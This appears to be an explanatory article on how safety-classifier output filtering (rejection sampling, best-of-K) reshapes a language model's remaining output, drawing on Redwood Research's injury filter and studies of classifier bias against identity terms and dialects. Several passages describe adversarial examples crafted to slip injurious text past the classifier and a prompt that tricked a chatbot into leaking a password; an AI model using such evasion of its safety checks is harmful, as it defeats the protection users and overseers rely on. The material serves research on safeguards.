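# How filtering with a safety classifier changes the rest of a language model's output

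## What does it mean to filter a model's outputs with a safety classifier?

Output filtering is a way to keep a language model from giving users a banned kind of text, such as instructions for making a weapon. A second model, the safety classifier, scores how likely the language model's output is to be of the banned kind. If the score is too high, the system withholds the output. In the simplest setup, the system then has the language model generate new outputs until one scores low enough.

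Classifiers make mistakes, and people who build filters usually prefer rejecting harmless text to letting harmful text through. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to keep physical injuries out of machine-written stories. About 2.4% of the unfiltered sentences contained an injury, but the filter rejected about 30% of all unfiltered sentences. Most of the rejected text was therefore harmless text that the classifier scored as too close to the banned kind. Those scores may depend on topic, dialect or style, in which case the remaining outputs will differ from the original ones in ways that nobody chose.

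### The sampling loop

The generator is the language model that proposes the text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. It works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The generator writes by drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different text on each run.

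The classifier takes the prompt and the output together and returns a score between 0 and 1. The builder picks a threshold, and the system rejects any output that scores above it, so a lower threshold is stricter. The score may not match the actual probability that the output is unsafe. In an early account of the injury project, Redwood Research called its classifier "extremely uncalibrated" and reported that the real chance of injury at a score of 10% was much lower than 10%.

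The loop then runs as follows.

1. The generator draws one output for the prompt.
2. The classifier scores that output in the light of the prompt.
3. If the score does not exceed the threshold, the system returns the output and stops.
4. If it does, the system discards the output and goes back to the first step with the same prompt. The generator keeps no memory of the failed attempt.
5. After a fixed number of failures the system gives up and returns some substitute, such as an empty text or a stock reply.

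Sampling from the generator until the classifier accepts an output is called rejection sampling. The acceptance rate, Z(x), is the share of the generator's outputs for a prompt x that the classifier accepts. Finding an acceptable output takes 1/Z(x) draws on average, which is two draws when the acceptance rate is one half and a hundred when it is 1%. If the system gives up after a hundred attempts at a 1% acceptance rate, it will fail to find an acceptable output about 37% of the time.

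Leaving aside cases where the attempts run out, the user receives an output drawn from the filtered distribution. In this distribution, every rejected output has probability zero, and every accepted output has its original probability divided by Z(x), the total original probability of the accepted outputs. The accepted outputs therefore keep their relative probabilities, and the probability removed from the rejected outputs is spread over them in proportion.

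Suppose a knight in a story enters the kitchen, and the generator gives 67% probability to sentences in which he eats, 30% to sentences in which he sharpens his sword and 3% to sentences in which he cuts himself. A perfect filter would remove only the last group, so the knight would eat 69% of the time and sharpen his sword 31% of the time. If an overly strict classifier also rejected the sword-sharpening, he would always eat. That classifier would reject a third of the text, about nine tenths of it harmless, and remove a whole subject from the story.

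### Why designers set strict thresholds

Rejecting the sword-sharpening is a false positive, because the output was harmless. A false negative is a banned output that the classifier accepts. For example, one early version of Redwood's classifier accepted "It had the effect that you'd expect" directly after a character had aimed a gun at a man and pulled the trigger.

Lowering the threshold lets fewer banned outputs through but rejects more harmless ones. This looks like an easy choice to a designer who regards a single false negative as a catastrophe, because a false positive seems to require only another draw. Redwood Research called a classifier with this bias "conservative". It may reject many safe outputs, provided that it never passes a dangerous one and that the rejections don't reduce the quality of the text much. The last condition is the weak point, because whether a classifier meets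 it depends on how one measures quality.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In this deliberately small task, the system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add one more without injuring a person or an animal, or making an existing injury worse. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. Ziegler and colleagues say the choice of injuries was arbitrary. They wanted a category that ordinary people could recognise, so that they could push the failure rate very low and still measure it.

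Their generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, further trained on an archive of fan fiction. The classifier had 304 million parameters and learned from 166,210 passages labelled by contractors. The researchers had chosen source stories that were more violent than usual. Training treated passages marked "Unsure" as injurious, which biased the classifier towards rejection even before anyone set a threshold. Contractors then wrote injurious sentences that the classifier wrongly accepted, first by hand and later with software that suggested word substitutions. The researchers also used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the hand-written sentences, and they retrained the classifier on these examples.

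They trained four classifiers, one without this adversarial training and three with increasing amounts of it. For each, they chose the lowest threshold that left human raters nearly indifferent between filtered and unfiltered text, though this test has its own problems. The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%.

These settings let very few injuries through on ordinary prompts, which was the project's aim. In a test set of 100,033 passages, labellers found 2,447 injurious ones, about 2.4%, and the classifier without adversarial training missed two of them. The researchers estimated that about 0.003% of filtered sentences would still contain an injury. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%.

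The same classifier rejected 25.5% of the harmless passages. Put the two figures together and take a hundred random completions: two or three contain an injury, and the filter catches practically all of those, along with about 25 of the harmless ones. That is roughly ten harmless sentences lost for every injurious one. (The first version of the paper gives the overall rejection rate as about 30%. In the version for the NeurIPS conference, Ziegler and colleagues give about 25%. The test-set figures imply 26% to 30%, depending on the classifier.)

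During sampling the classifiers rejected much more, 50 to 60% of everything the generator proposed. The rate was higher because the system keeps sampling from each prompt until an output passes, so prompts with low acceptance rates supply far more than their share of the proposals. If nine prompts have an acceptance rate of 80% and one has a rate of 10%, one draw from each gives an average rejection rate of 27%. Sampling until every prompt has an accepted sentence takes about 21 draws, and 53% of them fail. The average rejection rate doesn't show that most prompts in such a collection have few outputs rejected while a few have nearly all of them rejected.

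In the most extreme cases, none of 100 attempts passed and the injury filter returned an empty completion. This happened for between 3 and 13 of 5,000 prompts, depending on the classifier. Some of these prompts made an injury hard to avoid, such as one that ends just after a searing pain shoots through the narrator. The failure is harder to justify for others, such as an encyclopaedic passage about melanin and eye colour and a description of a magic potion's ingredients.

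The loop can run with far fewer false positives. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a customer-service chatbot that held a secret password, using a prompt that tricked it into revealing the password about one time in five. Six copies of a language model checked each reply, and four disapprovals made the chatbot try again. The system generated 1,137 replies to get 1,000 approved ones, and only one of the 137 it rejected was harmless. But 32 of the approved replies leaked something about the password, a failure rate of 3.2%, which is about a thousand times the injury filter's. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, since leaks were common under that prompt and injuries are rare in fan fiction. Still, the two systems sit near opposite ends of the tradeoff between rejecting harmless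 outputs and approving harmful ones.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research later wrote that the results were weaker than its staff had hoped and that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. The staff had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but they still found failures by sampling at random. Adversarial training had not lowered the random failure rate or removed the worst failures. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools, one researcher produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier scored it at 0.10%, well under the threshold. Redwood attributed the weak results to small models that could not fit the adversarial examples, contractors whose examples were mostly borderline, and too few rounds of retraining.

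These admissions concern false negatives, mostly when the classifier is under attack. They don't change the counts of harmless text it rejected, and the project is useful for studying side effects because of those counts.

### Four uses of a verdict

When a classifier rejects an output, the system can draw another or do something else, and that choice determines where the probability of the rejected outputs goes. Rejection sampling, which draws again, moves it to other outputs of the same generator. The user sees an ordinary reply, with no sign that an output was rejected. In their survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) called this method the most common way to handle an unsafe response between generation and display.

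The same survey lists a related method, generating several responses and ranking them. In best-of-K, the system generates K outputs and returns the one that the classifier scores as safest. This method needs no threshold and never runs out of attempts. However, it favours the output with the safest score on every prompt, even when all K outputs are harmless.

A system can also refuse, or pass the request to another model. Large AI companies document this use for their public products in 2025 and 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which a classifier reads each response in batches as the model writes it, together with the user's request. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check. In a trial, the system flagged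 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its 2025 predecessor, and both rates are far lower than the injury filter's.

Later safeguards flag a broader range of requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests flagged by the classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and they would sometimes flag harmless requests, though they fired in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives Opus 5 as the substitute. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but it deliberately chose a wider safety margin and expected to keep blocking some benign uses. OpenAI runs extra checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests, and may then withhold the content or offer the user a retry with a faster, less capable model.

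Here too, a low average rate can hide a very high rate on some types of question. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) put medical test questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API and logged 1,945 refusals. On one benchmark, RareBench, only six responses were left to score. None of the refused questions went to a substitute model, probably because API customers have to set one up themselves. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes this requirement for two later models, and adds that the company's apps switch automatically and show which model wrote the reply. Anyone who looks can see a refusal or a switch, unlike a second response drawn silently to replace the first.

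Finally, a developer can train the generator using the classifier, either on accepted outputs as examples or with the classifier's score as a reward. Redwood Research planned this as its second step because repeatedly running a generator and a classifier is slow, and a retrained generator would not need the loop. Any bias in the classifier then passes into the generator, and further rounds of training can add to it.

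Training-data filtering is a separate practice, though it may use a similar classifier. It removes items from the data before the model learns from them, whereas an output filter acts on what the model writes without changing the model. OpenAI reports using safety classifiers to reduce harmful and sensitive material in GPT-5.6's training data.

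## How far can a filter move the outputs that remain?

When a system discards an output and draws another, the acceptance rate determines how far the overall distribution of outputs moves, but not which harmless outputs become rarer. Two filters can reject the same share of text, yet one may remove a subject that the other barely affects.

### The filtered distribution

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator writes output y for prompt x, and let a(x,y) be the probability that the filter accepts it. With a fixed threshold, a is either 0 or 1, but other designs use values in between. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that accepts flagged text with a tiny probability, such as one in a hundred million, so that the sampling loop cannot run forever.

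On any single draw, the system writes y and accepts it with probability p(y|x)a(x,y). The acceptance rate Z(x) is the sum of this product over all possible outputs, so a draw fails with probability 1 − Z(x). To return y on the third draw, the system must first fail twice, which gives a probability of (1 − Z)² × p × a. The probabilities for the first, second, third and later draws form a geometric series, which adds up to

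q(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x).

This is the filtered distribution.

Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely continuations. Three are banned, 17 are harmless battle scenes and 80 are other harmless text. The filter rejects all three banned continuations, 12 of the battle scenes and five of the others. It accepts the remaining 80, so Z is 0.8, and the probability of each accepted continuation rises from 1% to 1.25%. Only five of those 80 are battle scenes, so the share of harmless battle scenes in the output falls from 17% to 6.25%. A perfect filter would have rejected only the three banned continuations, raising the share slightly to 17.5%.

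A threshold filter leaves the relative odds of any two accepted outputs unchanged. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is a hundred times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If the filter accepts both sentences, the first remains a hundred times more likely. They conclude that filtering doesn't distort the model's knowledge or reasoning in the outputs that pass.

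Filtering preserves the relative odds of the individual outputs that remain, but it can change the relative odds of different kinds of output. In the example above, any two surviving continuations are still equally likely, but the odds of a harmless battle scene against other text have dropped from 17:80 to 5:75, less than a third of what they were. A group's share after filtering is its old share times its own acceptance rate, divided by the overall acceptance rate. The filter accepts 29% of the harmless battle scenes and 80% of all continuations, so the share of harmless battle scenes falls from 17% to 6.25%.

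### What the acceptance rate limits

The same reasoning works for any feature, meaning any property of an output that one can count or score. Let f be its value, such as the number of words, or 1 for a battle scene and 0 for anything else. Write E_p for an average over the generator's outputs and E_q for an average over the filtered ones. From the formula for q,

E_q[f] = E_p[f a] / Z.

Subtract the original average, and remember that Z is itself the average of a:

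E_q[f] − E_p[f] = (E_p[f a] − E_p[f] E_p[a]) / Z = Cov(f, a) / Z.

For harmless battle scenes, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.17 × 0.8, or −0.086. Dividing by 0.8 gives −0.1075, the fall of 10.75 percentage points.

A feature's average therefore moves only if the feature is correlated with acceptance, whatever the reason for the correlation. Suppose the banned continuations and the battle scenes average 30 words, the other texts average 20, and length has no effect on acceptance within each group. The average output still shrinks from 22 words to 20.6, because the filter removes a larger share of the longer group. For a threshold filter, the shift in standard deviations equals the feature's correlation with acceptance times the square root of (1 − Z)/Z. When Z is 0.8, the square root is one half, so a feature with a correlation of −0.2 falls by a tenth of a standard deviation.

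Two measures describe the movement of the whole distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outputs. For a threshold filter, take the set of all accepted outputs. Its probability was Z and is now 1, a difference of 1 − Z. No other set can differ by more. A set gains probability only through its accepted members, and all the accepted outputs together gain 1 − Z. It loses probability only through its rejected members, and all the rejected outputs together had 1 − Z to lose. So

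total variation = 1 − Z.

The outputs with a given feature form a set, so the feature's frequency can change by at most 1 − Z, which is 20 percentage points in the example.

KL divergence is the average, over the filtered outputs, of the logarithm of q/p. Under a threshold filter this ratio is 1/Z for every output that a user can receive, so the average is simple:

KL(q||p) = −ln Z.

With Z at 0.8, this comes to 0.22 nats. Both results are exact only for a filter that always accepts or always rejects a given output. If acceptance is partly random, they become upper limits, and the real change can be far smaller. For example, if a filter accepts flagged text one time in a hundred million and flags every output for some prompt, Z is tiny, yet the filtered distribution is identical to the original because every output had the same chance of acceptance.

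The three filters below all reject 20 of the 100 continuations, including every banned one. They have the same acceptance rate, total variation distance and KL divergence.

| Filter | Banned texts rejected | Battle scenes rejected | Other texts rejected | Harmless battle scenes in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects harmless text regardless of subject | 3 | 3 | 14 | 17.5% |
| Filter in the example | 3 | 12 | 5 | 6.25% |
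| Rejects all battle scenes | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0% |

The limit of 1 − Z also does little to protect rare kinds of output. If a dialect appears in 1% of the outputs, a filter that accepts 99% of them can eliminate the dialect with a KL divergence of only 0.01. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL divergence implies that a model's capabilities are largely preserved. That may be fair for abilities that show up in much of the output, but a small KL divergence is not evidence that a minority subject or dialect has survived.

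### Why redrawing changes the least

Given a fixed set of verdicts, no method of obeying them departs less from the generator, in KL divergence, than rejection sampling. Kim and colleagues prove this in a few lines. If r is any distribution that never produces a rejected output, then

KL(r||p) = KL(r||q) − ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when r is the filtered distribution q. Every alternative therefore diverges from the model's original distribution by at least −ln Z. The proof holds whether or not the filter's verdicts are correct, and Kim and colleagues do not address how to design an accurate filter. In the battle-scene example, rejection sampling changes the distribution as little as possible while enforcing all 20 rejections, even though 17 of them were mistakes.

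A common alternative to rejection sampling is to block forbidden tokens while the model is writing. This is faster, but it changes the relative probabilities of acceptable texts. Suppose the forbidden word is "malaria". Sentences that begin "Mosquitoes raise the risk of" often end in "malaria", so rejection sampling discards many of them and the opening becomes less common in the output. Token blocking leaves the opening as common as before and forces a different ending. On one test problem, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) found that drawing more samples with token blocking from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct brought them no closer to the correct filtered distribution.

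Another option is to ask the generator to meet the filter's criterion, then filter what it writes. Kim and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and a filter that accepted only texts containing "amazing". Without instructions, about one text in 435 passed, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.1. Instructions to use the word raised the acceptance rate but made the accepted texts more alike. Their average similarity in meaning rose from 0.365 under plain rejection sampling to 0.488, and "amazing" clustered near the beginning instead of appearing throughout. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that little has changed only if the texts being filtered come from the original generator with its original prompt.

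Plain rejection sampling is accurate but slow when the acceptance rate is low. For constraints that the opening of a text can already violate, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) saves time by ruling out openings that cannot lead to a valid text. In its software-testing benchmarks, this cut rejection rates to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, in cases where an older adaptive method still rejected over 99% after 1,000. A sampler can rule out fewer openings when a safety classifier judges the finished text, because most openings can still lead to a text the classifier would accept if the ending is harmless.

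### What the injury filter rejected

About nine in ten of the completions rejected by Redwood Research's injury filter were harmless. Per 1,000 random completions, the classifier without adversarial training rejected about 273, of which 24 described injuries and 249 were harmless. This share is calculated from Ziegler and colleagues' base rate and false positive rate; they don't report it themselves.

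A perfect filter would have rejected only the 24 completions that involved injuries. No feature's frequency could then have moved by more than 2.4 points, and the KL divergence would have been about 0.02 if every prompt had the same acceptance rate. The actual filter rejected 273 completions, which raises the limit to 27 points. On the same assumption, the KL divergence is 0.32, about thirteen times as large. So nearly all of the potential for side effects came from false positives. The calculation doesn't show how much the filter changed the frequency of any particular subject, since the 249 harmless completions it rejected might have been a fair sample of the harmless text or might all have resembled one another.

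Prompts also differ from one another, which is why the rejection rate rose from about 30% for random completions to between 50 and 60% during sampling. While developing the classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues used KL divergence to set thresholds, aiming for 0.5 because an early test had found no significant loss of quality at that level. The thresholds they later chose by human preference were almost the same, so 0.5 is a fair estimate of the divergence for the finished filters too.

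If every prompt had an acceptance rate Z of 70%, the KL divergence, −ln Z, would be only 0.36. The few prompts that raise the rejection rate during sampling also raise the average KL divergence, because −ln Z increases steeply as Z approaches zero.

For illustration, let 90% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.75 and the other 10% a rate of 0.1.

- Random completions: the filter rejects 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 31%.
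- Proposals during sampling: the average prompt needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.1 = 2.2 draws to get one accepted output, so the filter rejects 1.2 of every 2.2 proposals, or 55%.
- KL divergence: the average over prompts is 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.49.

All three results are close to the published ones, but many other mixtures of prompts would fit equally well, so the match doesn't show what the real prompts were like. In this mixture, the filter rejects 90% of the generator's proposals on the difficult tenth of the prompts and 25% on the rest. The difficult tenth therefore produces three quarters of the rejected proposals and nearly half of the average KL divergence.

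Ziegler and colleagues' method for estimating their failure rate provides more direct evidence. For each prompt in the calculation, they generated 100 further completions, counted how many the classifier accepted, and weighted the prompt by the inverse of that share. The weights ran from 1 to 100. At a weight of 1, the classifier accepted all 100 completions, so the filter had no detectable effect in that sample. At a weight of 100, it accepted only one, which implies a total variation distance of 0.99 and a KL divergence of 4.6. These extreme estimates are rough, because a prompt with one accepted completion could easily have had none or three.

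The weights matter for measuring side effects because users with difficult prompts also receive an output, after more draws. Generating one output per prompt, deleting the flagged ones and comparing the remainder with the full set would underrepresent these prompts, on which the filter has the most effect. In the illustration, difficult prompts account for 10% of what users ask and 10% of what they receive, but only 1.5% of the texts left after a single round of deletion.

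It would also mix up two effects. Deleting texts changes which prompts are represented, whereas redrawing keeps every prompt and changes only the answer, unless the attempts run out. A subject that comes up only in answers to the difficult prompts may be a small part of the total output and still disappear for everyone who asks about it. Suppose the subject appears in 90% of the outputs for those prompts and in no others. It then appears in 9% of all unfiltered outputs, and the filter could remove all of them without changing any of the three averages.

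### Best-of-K

Best-of-K spreads its effect differently. It returns a given output only if the other K − 1 draws all have worse scores. Welbl and colleagues write the resulting probability as proportional to

p(y|x) × (1 − F(y))^(K−1),

where F(y) is the share of the generator's outputs that score as safe as y or safer. A threshold filter multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same number. Here the multiplier depends on the output's rank. When K is 4 and there are many outputs with different scores, the safest becomes about four times as likely as before, while one in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. Their relative odds have changed by a factor of eight, even if both are entirely harmless.

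In the battle-scene example, best-of-4 could remove more of the harmless battle scenes than the threshold did. Suppose the five that the classifier accepted scored only just below the threshold. The 25 worst-scoring continuations then include all 17 harmless battle scenes. Best-of-4 returns one of those 25 only when all four draws come from among them, which happens 0.4% of the time. Harmless battle scenes would therefore fall from 6.25% of the output under the threshold filter to less than 0.4%.

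Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between best-of-K and the original generator is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, an expression researchers had long used as the exact value. The bound is close to the true value when each output is so improbable that the same text is unlikely to come up twice in K draws, as is the case for most long texts. It can be far too high when a few outputs dominate. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as K increases and is 3.6 at K = 100.

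For K = 4 the bound is 0.64, which is the KL divergence of a threshold filter that accepts 53% of outputs. The bound holds for each prompt separately, so best-of-4 cannot change any prompt's outputs as much as a threshold filter that accepts only 1% of them, whose divergence is 4.6. But best-of-4 also changes the outputs for prompts where a threshold filter would accept everything. If the prompt asks for a soup recipe, the generator's outputs may all be harmless, but best-of-4 will still favour the kind of recipe the classifier scores as safest.

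The cap on how far best-of-K can change the outputs also limits how well it protects against banned ones. If 90% of the outputs for a prompt are banned, all four draws are banned 66% of the time, and the system returns one of them. A threshold filter that recognised the banned outputs would reject all four and either draw again or stop. The two methods also differ in the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the generator to the filtered system. This is infinite for a threshold filter, which gives zero probability to some texts that the generator could write. For best-of-K, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of K − 1 − ln K, or 1.6 when K is 4.

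Welbl and colleagues combined the two methods to save computation. Their system drew up to four outputs and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. When most outputs for a prompt pass, such a system behaves almost exactly like a threshold filter and doesn't change the relative odds of the accepted outputs. When few pass, it usually returns the lowest-scoring output, so what the user reads depends on small differences in the classifier's scores.

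## Which harmless content is removed along with the banned kind?

A feature becomes rarer only if it is correlated with rejection, so a filter's side effects depend on which harmless texts the classifier wrongly rejects. These mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of text. A classifier learns whatever separates the two labels in its training examples, including words and settings that often appear with the banned content but are harmless themselves. The people who label those examples also misjudge some kinds of text more than others. Finally, a strict threshold rejects text with borderline scores, which are common for irony, quotation, figures of speech and dialects that were rare in the classifier's training data.

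Most of the evidence comes from studies of toxicity classifiers, which companies built to moderate online comments. In these studies, "toxic" usually means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

### Identity terms

An early toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in a test set from the same source, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, and the classifier had few examples for learning to tell an insult from a self-description. "Queer" and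 "homosexual" were also four or five times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "feminist" and "atheist" were not.

To measure how identity terms affect a classifier's false positives, researchers wrote sentence templates, such as one in which a speaker states an identity and invites questions, and filled them with many different identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Within each template only the identity term changed, so any difference in false positives between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

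They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data and retrained the classifier. These passages contained the affected terms, and nearly all were harmless. The differences in false positive rate between terms shrank by 29% in total, with almost no loss of general accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The imbalance in the data was therefore a cause of the differences, though most of the variation between terms remained after retraining.

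Dixon and colleagues tested a classifier but didn't use it to filter text. Their explanation should still apply to output filters for other categories. Injuries in stories tend to happen near swords, guns and hospitals, so an injury classifier could likewise learn to detect the setting rather than the injury.

### Dialect and the people who label it

Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive, abusive or hateful language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

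Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The first labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white users. For the second classifier, the figures for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates count only tweets that the crowdworkers had considered harmless, so they leave out harmless tweets that the crowdworkers had mislabelled.

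A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the first classifier favoured African American English. It was more accurate on that dialect than on white-aligned English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because most of the African American English tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive" and the classifier predicted the same label.

Sap and colleagues also asked new crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same in every condition, so the labels depended partly on the instructions.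 The study did not filter any outputs or training data, but any filter trained on such labels would start with the same bias.

### How a strict threshold treats doubt

The injury project had a base rate of about 2.4% and used thresholds of around 0.2%. If a classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a sentence with no evidence either way would score about 2.4% and be rejected. To pass, a sentence would need enough signs of harmlessness to cut the odds of an injury to about a twelfth of the base rate.

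A sentence about soup easily scores below the filter's threshold. But if a fifth of the sentences about sword fights contain an injury, a harmless one passes only if its wording lowers the estimated odds of injury more than a hundredfold. Text in an unfamiliar idiom may give the classifier little evidence either way, so its score stays near the base rate and the filter rejects it. Redwood's scores were not accurate probabilities, so these figures are only illustrative, but the problem arises whenever a threshold is far below the base rate.

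Training labels can also make a classifier reject doubtful cases, as they did when Redwood counted "Unsure" as injurious. Welbl and colleagues trained their output filter to predict the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic, and set its threshold at 0.01. A comment that one rater in ten found toxic had a target score of 0.1, ten times the threshold. When they later asked people to rate generated text, their instructions left it unclear how to treat sarcasm, quotations of toxic language, neutral reports of war and crime, educational text about sexual health, and slurs reclaimed by the group they target. If even a few raters called such a text toxic, a classifier that predicted their votes perfectly would reject it.

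Low thresholds can also widen the gap between dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares toxicity scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. Nearly all the standard posts scored very close to zero, while the median for African American English was about 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore reject about half of the African American English posts but few of the standard ones. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

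### Effects on a generator's text

Welbl and colleagues studied filtering both training data and outputs, but their main results about social groups come from filtering training data. They scored the documents in a large web collection with Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, removed those above a cutoff, and trained new language models on the rest. Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, but the strictest cutoff, 0.05, removed 78% of the collection.

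The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs from the generator trained on unfiltered data, and in 4.1% of its flagged outputs (those that scored above 0.5). An output containing the word was therefore about six times as likely to be flagged as an average output. For the generator trained under the strictest cutoff, the word appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. The share of flagged outputs containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7% between the two generators.

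The 30.2% is a share of the flagged outputs, which had become much rarer, so it doesn't mean that the new generator wrote more about gay people. As openly abusive text disappeared, text that happened to contain a suspect word made up more of what the classifier still flagged. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Other false positives had no obvious connection to any group. After both training-data and output filtering, Perspective API still gave a score of 0.95 to an advertisement for learning the double bass and bassoon, 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale, and 0.81 to a review of a music program called "Idiot B+". Human raters found that most of the outputs with very high scores after strong filtering were harmless. A developer who responded to such scores with a stricter filter would mostly remove harmless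 text.

Welbl and colleagues measured the generators' loss on existing text to find out what filtering had made them worse at predicting. Loss is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. The original generator had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering the training data raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among four ethnic groups, the original generator had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most on that text. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, which widened an existing gap.

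This may be because Perspective API scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. When the original generator continued tweets in both dialects, the automatic scores were again clearly higher for African American English, but human raters found the continuations about equally toxic, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10. The raters judged only 100 continuations per dialect, but their ratings suggest that much of the gap in the automatic scores was classifier error.

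The sizes of these effects don't transfer to output filtering. A generator trained without certain documents may never learn to write well about a group, whereas an output filter doesn't change the generator. The classifier's errors do transfer, because it would make the same ones whether it filtered training data or outputs. Welbl and colleagues found that best-of-4 output filtering increased loss slightly, and by similar amounts, for all groups, but even severe bias of this kind can fail to show up in loss.

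A second study from 2021, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues), comes closer to output filtering. It applied four methods to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. One was best-of-10 with a toxicity classifier. The other three either trained GPT-2 further on harmless text or changed its token probabilities during generation.

Xu and colleagues' largest numbers come from measuring perplexity under the steering methods, not the filter. Perplexity, like loss, rises as a model finds a text less probable. One steering method multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They left the filter, best-of-10, out of this test because it acts only after generation and, by their account, has the same perplexity as the unfiltered model. That is true of the underlying generator,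 but filtering changes the distribution of the final output, so the omission isn't evidence that the filter did less harm.

The human evaluation did include best-of-10. Each system continued the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Crowdworkers then compared an unmodified GPT-2 continuation with one from a randomly chosen method. The modified systems did worse on topic, fluency and style after prompts in African American English. The drop was largest for topic, and all four methods tended to change the subject.

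The result for best-of-10 alone is rough because so few prompts were divided among four methods. The comparison also measured quality, not how much of the dialect remained. Xu and colleagues blame classifiers that treat the dialect itself as toxic, which fits what Sap and colleagues had found. They also mention another reason for the filter's poor results: GPT-2 rarely writes a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt, so ten draws may not contain a good one.

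### DALL·E 2's missing women

The best-documented case in a commercial product is OpenAI's 2022 image generator, DALL·E 2. Before training it, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set strict thresholds, reasoning that it could teach a model more later but could hardly make it forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

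To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Filtering reduced explicit output, as intended, but it also increased the share of men in images generated from the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered copy generated more men than women, while the filtered copy generated almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, even if it contained similar numbers of both. The way OpenAI built the classifiers or defined their categories may also have biased them. Either cause would make the filters remove more pictures of women than of men.

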